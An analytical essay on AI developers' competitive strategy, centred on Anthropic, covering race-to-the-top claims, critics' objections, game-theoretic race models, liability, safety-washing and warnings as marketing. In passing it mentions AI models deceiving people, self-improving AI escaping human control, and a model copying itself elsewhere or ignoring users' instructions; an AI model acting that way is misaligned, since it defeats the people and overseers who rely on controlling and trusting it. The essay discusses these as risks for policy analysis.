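In 2023 Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need to work with large models. First, the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human ability. Second, some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Third, researchers need to see how safety methods and dangers change as models grow. Fourth, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

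Anthropic's work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, only partly supports the argument that safety research requires powerful models. In 2023 its researchers broke the activity of a tiny one-layer model into pieces that people could understand, and in 2024 they got a similar method to work on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. They could make the initial discovery on a tiny model, but they had to try the method on a much larger one to learn whether it worked there.

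Researchers did not have to own a very capable model to study one, however. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers that a model learns in training), so anyone with enough chips can download a very capable system and study how it works inside. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Amodei wants a law that would place such evaluators at other developers too. If that happens, researchers could study the best models without a safety-minded company having to train any. Anthropic could answer that, until such a law exists, outsiders can work only at companies that let them in, and that models with published weights are usually some months behind the best private ones. That delay matters if a danger appears first in the most capable models, as Mythos's hacking ability did.

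A September 2026 essay by Amodei makes Anthropic's early years at the frontier harder to defend. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he rejected the 2023 call for a pause as premature. He wrote that the models of that time could not deceive people or act as coherent agents, and that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. If so, researchers do need very capable models now. But in 2023 Anthropic had justified its place at the frontier partly by what it would learn from that year's models, and on his account researchers could learn little from them about the dangers that matter most.

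How much frontier research can achieve depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. *Core views* describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are nearly good enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's job is to prove this and persuade the world to stop developing AI.

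The argument for building is strongest if making AI safe is hard but possible. A careful developer adds little if safety is easy, and if it is impossible, another frontier developer brings disaster closer unless its evidence persuades everyone else in time. Anthropic concedes that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so the evidence could come too late. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues that the company looks great if the problems are hard but its methods can solve them, and that things look grim for everyone if its methods can't. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complains that Amodei asserts the hopeful view more than he argues for it. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

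### Do rivals copy the careful company?

Amodei describes three ways a careful company could improve other companies. They can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, they have to match its practices to attract the best staff, and its public reports on risk help society oversee the industry. His most specific evidence is about recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because a few hundred researchers have enormous bargaining power. But Amodei is describing his own success, and he calls the practice "X" without giving an example.

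The spread of safety frameworks is easier to check. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This order fits Amodei's story. But the British government had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to write frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Anthropic's policy was probably a template for frameworks that governments were going to demand anyway, and it may have made that demand easier to accept.

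Even some critics accept part of the claim. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly hostile analysis on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Amodei cites California's SB 53 as an example of this influence. He says that Anthropic played a key role in the law when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

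But companies can copy weak practices just as easily. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces. One is that Anthropic was the first developer to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. OpenAI later added its own compliance framework. New laws probably explain most of that, just as summits explain much of the earlier spread. Still, if Anthropic takes credit when other companies copy its stronger practices, it should also accept some blame when they copy weaker ones.

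When Anthropic attracts worried researchers from OpenAI or Google by appealing to responsibility, it also leaves fewer people to object inside the companies with weaker practices. Seven people left OpenAI together to found Anthropic.

### How much does the careful company speed things up?

Anthropic has acknowledged that it could make the race faster. *Core views* calls this "a difficult trade-off", and the company said at the time that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Amodei now writes that a race to the top works better if the careful company leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

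The following calculation uses invented numbers to show what is at stake. Suppose that one developer's system will turn out to be decisive, in the sense that the safety of that system settles whether there is a catastrophe. Without a careful entrant, the risk is 20%. With one, there is a 30% chance that the entrant's system is the decisive one, and that system carries a risk of 10%. Otherwise a rival's system is decisive, and because the rivals have had to hurry, their risk has risen to 22%. The total is then

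0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 22% = 18.4%.

The entrant has made the world slightly safer. But if the extra competition raises the rivals' risk to 25%, the total risk is 20.5%, and the entrant should have stayed out. The break-even point is a rivals' risk of about 24.3%. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Invented case | Chance the entrant's system is decisive | Entrant's risk | Rivals' risk | Total risk |
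|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | – | – | 20% | 20% |
| Rivals hurry a little | 30% | 10% | 22% | 18.4% |
| Rivals hurry more | 30% | 10% | 25% | 20.5% |
| Entrant is only slightly safer | 30% | 17% | 22% | 20.5% |
| Rivals copy its safety practices | 30% | 10% | 18% | 15.6% |
| Entrant races harder | 40% | 10% | 25% | 19.0% |
| Entrant races harder and so do rivals | 40% | 10% | 27% | 20.2% |

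With these numbers, an entrant that halves the risk of its own system can still do net harm if it adds five percentage points to the risk of everyone else's. Amodei's "race to the top" argument also concerns rivals' risk. If copying the entrant's safety practices lowers that risk more than hurrying to compete raises it, the risk falls below 20%, and the entrant helps even if it never builds the decisive system.

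The last two rows show how the argument can push a company to speed up. An entrant that has already made its rivals hurry can make the calculation favor entry again by improving its own chance of winning. That gives it a reason to race harder, which may make the rivals hurry again. In Calvin's list, Anthropic commented after a White House agreement on superintelligence that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. In his November essay, he says that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

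The assumption of a single decisive system also favours the entrant. If the entrant and its rivals all deploy powerful systems, any of which could independently cause a catastrophe, the risks add up. With risks of 10% and 22%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.78, or about 30%, which is much higher than if the entrant had never existed. In that case, a careful company helps only if it displaces careless ones, changes them or protects people from them. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, but this reply depends on defence keeping up with attack.

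A lead could also give a company time for safety research. CA23 suggests that Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead to do this research before going further. On present evidence, CA23 predicts a lead of less than a month, which would be too short for most research. CA23 infers the plan from the company's behaviour, and the plan is hard to reconcile with Amodei's denial that he wants to rush.

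To show the scale of the acceleration, Calvin points to deals for $500 billion of computing capacity, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Amodei answers that these are ordinary business and predate his call to slow the frontier. That is a fair defence against the charge of hypocrisy, but it does not make the acceleration smaller, because rivals respond to a competitor's models whatever the reason for building them.

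Some of Anthropic's growth may have slowed its competitors. Chips and experienced researchers are scarce, and this year OpenAI and Google cannot use the ones that Anthropic reserves or hires. Over a longer period, though, its spending encourages suppliers to make more chips. The invented example depends on a difference of about two percentage points, and nobody can estimate the real effect anywhere near that precisely.

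### The former allies

For most of its history, Anthropic counted people who worked on AI safety among its closest allies, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Its split with that community became very public in November 2026, when more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. The protesters included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

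The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using safety to attract investors and employees, and of quietly weakening its pledges. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

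The number of signatures is weak evidence about what safety researchers think. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and open-source advocates. They also include a co-founder of xAI. Few of these people can have turned against Anthropic for going too fast. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI, says the coalition's members disagree on almost everything but all see the danger in a company that convinces itself "its own dominance is the greater good".

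Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. This view is compatible with the argument, because the most careful company can be the most likely to cause a disaster simply by being ahead. In the invented example, the risk is 10% if the entrant builds the decisive system and 22% if a rival does. If the entrant's chance of building it rises to 70%, total risk falls to 13.6%. The entrant accounts for 7 points of that, more than all its rivals together.

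Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee, makes a better objection in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He joined in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing the letter. He thinks the founders were sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he says the company went from doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all, to staying near the frontier without speeding it up, to thinking it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement. In his view, it has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers strong models to distil (use to train cheaper models).

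Zarkesh worries most about how Anthropic judges other companies. Anthropic justifies its speed by saying that others would do worse, so it has a standing incentive to think badly of them. He noticed the same pressure in himself, and says he did not see its full extent until he had left. In the invented example, if the rivals' true risk is 12% instead of 20%, and the entrant raises it to 14%, total risk goes up from 12% to 12.8%, even though the entrant is still the safest developer. A company that overestimates how reckless its rivals are will therefore overestimate the good it does. If the race to the top works, the rivals become more careful, which weakens the case for staying ahead of them.

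Zarkesh does not want Anthropic to close. He credits it with useful safety research and real sacrifices, including a delay to its next large training run. He thinks it could now do a lot of good by agreeing with its rivals on a common pace, if it is willing to trust them. He sees a sign of good faith in OpenAI's decision to publish closely guarded figures on how well its base models predict text, although he admits that a pacing rule built on those figures might suit OpenAI.

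Anthropic says it has not changed its strategy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company is keeping its original vision and wants to prove that a careful developer can also succeed commercially. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei admits some mistakes but says that a good fraction of what critics dislike follows from a theory the company has held for years. He lists costly decisions that he thinks far outweigh the complaints, such as strict biological safeguards and the delay of Mythos. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, which Zarkesh never doubted. They are much weaker evidence about his complaint, because giving up revenue does not show how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

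## How does competition affect spending on safety?

Economists cannot observe how the past few years would have gone without Anthropic, but they can model how a rational company responds when a rival gets closer. Most of their models assume a trade-off between safety and competitiveness, because chips and researchers used for safety cannot also be used to make the next AI system stronger or release it sooner. The results depend heavily on who bears the losses when something goes wrong.

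### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

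A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, so it has no reason to skimp on safety.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

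*s* = µ/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams therefore reduce safety, because a team with a small chance of winning has little to lose by being reckless. A larger µ increases it, because differences in ability then matter more than cut corners.

If everyone's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead, Δ, limits how careful it can be. When the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can still win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. It will do so if winning that way is worth more to it than *s*(1 − *e*), its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader prevents this by setting its own safety at Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* at 1, meaning the runner-up gets nothing if the leader wins, the leader sets its safety at 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

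The table shows what the formulas give for the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. If µ is 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

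Enmity matters at least as much as the number of teams. When five teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. OpenAI's old promise to help a careful rival that was close to AGI amounted to setting enmity to zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms and considers a commercial way to reduce enmity, in which companies agree in advance to share enormous profits. Google already has a small stake in a rival's success, since it sells computing to Anthropic and earns money when Anthropic does well.

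Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous. That result depends on each team choosing its safety level once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and stop at any time. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they only go so far, but if the delay is long enough, they may race until disaster. The two results are about different information. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a company a reason to cut corners, while learning that the rival has stopped removes one. An inspector who published everything would reveal both kinds of information.

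### The Chicago model

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) replace the single safety choice with a limited budget that each firm divides between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, which is worth a great deal. Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom", which would harm everyone, but it delays AGI.

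When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of those resources on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they stand to lose more than they gain, on average, from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

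That is very close to the argument that AI is coming anyway, except that these firms want only profit. Outsiders cannot tell from the argument alone whether a company that uses it is sincerely worried or is doing what any business would do in its position.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes AGI more dangerous only when the number of firms is above the critical number. When there are fewer firms, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to make AGI less dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore increase the danger if few enough firms are at the frontier, and nobody knows whether today's handful of developers is above or below the critical number.

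The model also suggests that one firm's credible promise to go slowly makes its rivals slow down. This would support Anthropic's idea of a race to the top, but the result doesn't hold in every model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that rivals slow down if the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if it is small. With the paper's main parameter values, rivals hardly react to a small slowdown.

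Gan also separates two reasons for racing. A lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and arriving early improves its odds of commercial leadership. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe with three labs is 75%. If a lottery decided commercial leadership, so that speed gave no advantage, the chance would fall to 12%. If each lab instead took full account of the danger from its own research but still competed for leadership, it would fall only to 33%. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at the speed in that scenario. But they suggest that policies should target the reward for being first as well as the damage.

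Models differ on whether greater danger slows a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it doesn't, because the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out when a player decides when to deploy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) concludes that it can, in a model of two profit-maximising firms. The firms race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the danger is high, only holding back is stable.

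The disagreement seems to depend on whether waiting makes a company safer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a pause gives safety research time to catch up, and the rival can see the pause and join it. Waiting achieves very little if someone else would launch the same dangerous system next month. The result for two firms may therefore not hold when six or more developers in at least two countries are at the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can build up hidden capabilities before deploying them, as AI developers can.

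### A small example

The following model is only an illustration. Each of *n* equal firms puts a share *x* of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total speed. Its launch is safe with probability 1 − *x*, and it earns the prize only if the launch is safe. Firm *i* therefore maximises

(*x*ᵢ / total speed) × (1 − *x*ᵢ).

Starting from equal positions, a little more speed raises a firm's chance of winning at a proportional rate of (*n* − 1)/(*nx*). It lowers the chance of a safe launch at a rate of 1/(1 − *x*). A firm stops adding speed when the two are equal, which happens at

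*x* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1).

When two firms compete, each puts a third of its effort into speed, so a launch is safe with probability 2/3. That probability is 3/5 with three firms and 5/9 with five, and it never falls below 1/2 however many firms join. Most of the drop comes from adding the second firm, since a firm with no rivals would put almost nothing into speed.

The table varies who pays for an unsafe launch and what customers can see.

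| Invented case: chance that a launch is safe | Two firms | Three firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm loses the whole prize if the launch is unsafe | 67% | 60% | 56% |
| It keeps half the prize | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| It loses the prize and pays the same amount again in damages | 83% | 80% | 78% |
| It loses the prize, and customers value safety as much as speed | 75% | 71% | 69% |

In this example, the penalty for failure matters more than the number of firms. Five firms that face damages are safer than two that don't. If each of two firms could keep two-thirds of the prize after an unsafe launch, neither would spend anything on safety. Real companies can often keep most of the prize, because a harmful product may keep selling and its victims may not be customers.

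### When competition favours safety

Competition can push companies towards safety if customers notice which products are safer. A bank that buys an AI agent cares whether it deletes records or leaks account numbers, and can switch to a rival product if it does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because this work is hard to separate from improving the product. But it also argues that companies neglect catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers cannot easily see that a model is slightly less likely to help someone make a pathogen, and they have little reason to pay for that, since the benefit goes mostly to strangers.

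Liability can give a company a financial reason to avoid harming strangers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) calculates how much liability would lead a firm without rivals to launch at the right time. The ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it pays for should equal the ratio of customers' gains to its profit. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a third of the harm. Full liability would make it wait too long, because it would pay for all of the harm but receive only a third of the benefit.

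Competition upsets this balance. A firm may launch too early because the first product on the market wins customers who then find it hard to switch. It may also launch too late, because when two products share the same underlying technology, each firm can learn from the other's launch whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, firms tend to shift from launching too early to waiting too long. They assume, however, that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. This is reasonable for a faulty chatbot, but not for a model that has copied itself elsewhere or whose weights are public.

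Liability also stops deterring harm when a company can't pay for it. A pandemic could easily do more damage than Anthropic's or OpenAI's cash would cover, and once a company is bankrupt, its shareholders lose nothing more from further damages.

Insurance could help by charging risky developers before an accident. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, suggests that developers form a jointly owned (mutual) insurer and police each other through it. Each would then have a financial reason to object to a rival's carelessness. Insurers know much less about accidents that have never happened than about common ones, so premiums would probably be most accurate for the risks that already hurt business.

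Governments could also subsidize safety research. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit that would make AI safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. The credit might be easier to pass than a limit on development, but labs would still be racing each other, which could reduce the benefit. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to raise the share of computing it gives to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The chance would fall further if labs didn't respond by moving more computing from customers to capability research.

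A rule on speed that binds every firm avoids much of this. In the two-firm example, each firm expects to earn a third of the prize. If a rule held both to 10% of effort on speed, each would expect to earn 45%, and a launch would be safe 90% of the time. Purely selfish firms could therefore want such a rule.

If one firm adopted the 10% limit alone, its rival would slow down somewhat, cutting its own risk from 33% to 23%, and the chance of a safe launch would rise to 81%. But the careful firm's expected share of the prize would fall to 27%, while its rival's would rise to 54%. A firm that credibly committed to a 28% limit would gain slightly, because its rival would also ease off. The example therefore gives some support to a firm slowing down first, but only by a small amount.

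Two of the companies' leaders have said they would accept a common pause. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate one if every competitor stopped too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In the paper's model, a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster, even when both firms would have preferred to stop. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would not solve this problem on its own. Gan points out that it provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

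A large lead also lets a company be more careful. Suppose one of the two firms gets three times as much speed from the same effort. It then puts only about 25% of its effort into speed, while the other firm puts in about 40%. Overall, a launch is safe 70% of the time instead of 67%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar difference among human players. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. This is modest evidence about companies, because players in a game have no engineers or regulators and no reputation to protect. It does suggest watching the developers who have fallen behind as closely as the leaders.

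A lead as short as the one CA23 predicts for Anthropic would give the company little time to be cautious, and trying to gain a longer lead makes every company hurry.

### Can only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that investors and suppliers of computing will back only companies that appear to maximise profit, because they have enormous spending to justify. A developer that might hold back a finished model for ethical reasons is a poor partner for a cloud company with other choices. On this view, a developer that puts safety first either yields to this pressure or loses its place at the frontier, and its special corporate structure and voluntary safety policy will not last once they become expensive.

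Anthropic's computing contracts support part of this, because the company cannot cancel most of them and has to keep increasing its revenue to pay for them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that care less about future profits are less likely to hold back. Large bills due soon could have much the same effect on a company even if its managers are patient.

Competition forces every firm to maximise profit only when none has money to spare. That is closer to true of petrol stations on the same street than of frontier AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have large cash reserves, and Alphabet has income from advertising. OpenAI has stayed at the frontier despite heavy losses. Its investors presumably accept those losses because they expect profits later, not because they want to fund caution, but a company that can survive such losses can also afford some expensive decisions about safety.

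Gan assumes that a lab racing at full speed gives 5% of its computing to safety. If that were true of Anthropic, doubling the share would, by a rough calculation, have cost about $280 million in the second quarter, or 2.4% of revenue. That is roughly a third of the company's average quarterly adjusted operating profit in the first half of the year. Shareholders would notice, but the company would stay in the race. If Anthropic took the chips from capability research instead, it would lose speed rather than money, which might hurt it much more.

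The most careless developers don't seem to be winning either. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic better marks for safety than xAI, and Anthropic's revenue has grown about fourteenfold in a year. That would be less likely if neglecting safety were a great commercial advantage. But the comparison is weak evidence that safety causes success, because a company with more money can afford more safety researchers.

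The essay makes an exception for technical safety work, since companies want their products to be safe too. This exception covers a lot of what developers call safety. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do something dangerous and also easier to sell. But companies have a much weaker profit motive to prevent harms to third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

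The claim that only profit-maximisers survive is therefore too strong for companies with this much cash, though it may become more accurate if revenue stops growing while the computing bills continue. Commercial pressure probably affects the kind of safety work they do more than how much they spend on it. A developer could respond to competition by doubling its safety budget, spend all the extra money on reliability for business customers, and be no better prepared for a catastrophe.

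## Do safety work and warnings bring in business?

Companies find safety work easiest to defend to shareholders when it makes their models more reliable for business customers. Anthropic tells investors on the cover page of its prospectus that its legal form is consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. Its president, Daniela Amodei, made a more direct commercial argument at a *Wired* event in December 2025, saying that the market would reward safe AI. She reasoned that a business that builds its operations around a model wants one that makes fewer things up and produces less harmful content.

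Other companies make a similar case with less talk of a mission. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it advertised the model on its product page as 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer forbidden requests and 40% more likely to give factual answers. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend customers sued for copyright infringement over its assistants' output, provided they had left the built-in filters on. Google Cloud offered its customers similar protection a month later.

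These offers mostly concern harm to the buyer, such as false statements and lawsuits. They have much less to do with harm to strangers, which customers have little reason to pay to prevent.

Safety may also help companies recruit. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. It put Anthropic's two-year retention at 80%, compared with 67% at OpenAI. However, Google DeepMind's figure was 78%, and Anthropic's fast-rising shares gave people another reason to join and stay. The remaining argument is that a developer that already tests its models and writes up the results can comply more cheaply with a law such as California's SB 53.

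### One technique, two purposes

Some of the most profitable techniques in AI began as safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained software agents on people's preferences. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A separate model learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned to behave in ways that model scored highly. The researchers wanted a way to give machines goals that nobody can write as a formula.

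OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the retrained model's answers to GPT-3's, even when the retrained model was more than 100 times smaller. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, the retrained model made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The retrained model was safer and much easier to sell, and OpenAI released ChatGPT within the year. But when testers asked for abusive text, the retrained model's output was more abusive than GPT-3's, because it was better at following instructions.

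This overlap makes it hard to detect safety-washing, which is presenting ordinary or commercial work as safety work to look responsible. A company that uses one technique for both purposes can truthfully describe it either way. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it is a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately. He may well be right, but a company could use the same reasoning to count nearly all of its research as safety research.

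*Safetywashing* (2024) describes a way to check such claims. The study measured the general ability of dozens of models, using tests of skills such as knowledge and reasoning, and compared it with their scores on safety benchmarks. On many of these benchmarks, scores closely tracked general ability and also rose with the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by training a larger model.

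Suppose that 10 extra points of general ability usually come with 8 extra points on a test of truthfulness, and a new model gains 15 points of ability and 14 of truthfulness. The company could have expected 12 of those 14 points from the gain in ability alone, which leaves about 2 that special safety work might explain. The other 12 still benefit users, but they are poor evidence about motives, since a company that cared only about sales would have gained them too.

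Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and concluded that they have significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They called for better ways to connect scores with real-world harm. Even a sincere company would therefore struggle to prove that its safety work had made much difference.

### Danger as advertising

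Critics argue that the companies' warnings serve as advertising. People tend to believe a seller's admissions more readily than its praise for its own product. A company that says its model could break into a power grid is also saying that the model is extremely capable, and newspapers will report the claim as news.

In his 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong", Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, described a related pattern that he called criti-hype. Critics accept a company's sales claims and turn them into frightening predictions, which makes the product seem more important. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom and of abundance are two versions of the same hype, because both rest on the assumption that AI is, or soon will be, enormously powerful.

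Other critics think companies want to frighten legislators into writing rules that small rivals can't afford. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Expensive rules could plausibly favour large companies. If complying with a rule cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its revenue at the third quarter's rate, while a start-up might spend everything it earned. But SB 53 keeps its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, so at least that law does not put small rivals at this disadvantage. Ng and Sacks also have interests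 of their own, since both have invested in AI companies.

Warnings could also attract investors, and Anthropic's early history somewhat supports this. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, led a $580 million round in 2022. Both men also donated to work on AI risk. Their backing may have been essential when Anthropic had no product. But the two rounds make up only about 0.5% of the $141 billion that Anthropic has raised, by Mowshowitz's count. Most of the later investors were ordinary funds and technology companies.

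The critics' argument works even if nobody lies. A company might employ fifty people who each sincerely worry about a different danger, and its press office would give the most attention to the dangers that make the product sound impressive. Over time the company would talk mostly about dangers that help it sell, even if nobody planned this.

Marketing should explain warnings about what a model can do much better than warnings about its defects. A model that can break into computers can presumably also write and repair software, so a warning about it may attract customers. A company gains little by announcing that its model lies to users or ignores their instructions. The objection that airlines don't advertise by warning of crashes therefore applies mainly to warnings about defects.

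### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what we should expect to see if one motive dominates.

| Main motive | When warnings come | Main audience | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | When tests reveal a danger, even if the moment is awkward | People who can reduce the danger, such as officials and security teams | Sometimes large, in lost sales or time |
| Good business | When customers start asking about a risk | Customers, with a product that addresses the risk | Small, or repaid by sales |
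| Marketing | Around launches, funding rounds and share sales | Journalists and investors | Close to nothing |

Cost is the most informative of the three. A costly signal shows sincerity because an insincere company would not accept the loss it involves. The critics rely more on timing, which is weaker evidence. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models and filed confidential papers for a share sale within two weeks in mid-2026.

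These companies publish so often that some warnings would coincide with model releases by chance, even though the timing looks damning. Suppose a company releases an important model in one fortnight out of four and publishes a warning in three out of four. Without any coordination, the two would still fall in the same fortnight about five times a year. Share sales are rarer, so their timing is somewhat harder to attribute to chance. Even so, a company has no special reason to stop talking about risk when it is preparing to sell shares.

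### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights, was trained on about 8 million web pages, and could continue a piece of text plausibly. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right.

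Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and Caltech, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while making it harder for others to reproduce its work. Journalists had already tried the model, and some ran headlines about software too dangerous to release.

OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime it worked with outside researchers, including a Cornell team that found people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size. Two young researchers from Brown University built a copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing and put it online in August. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

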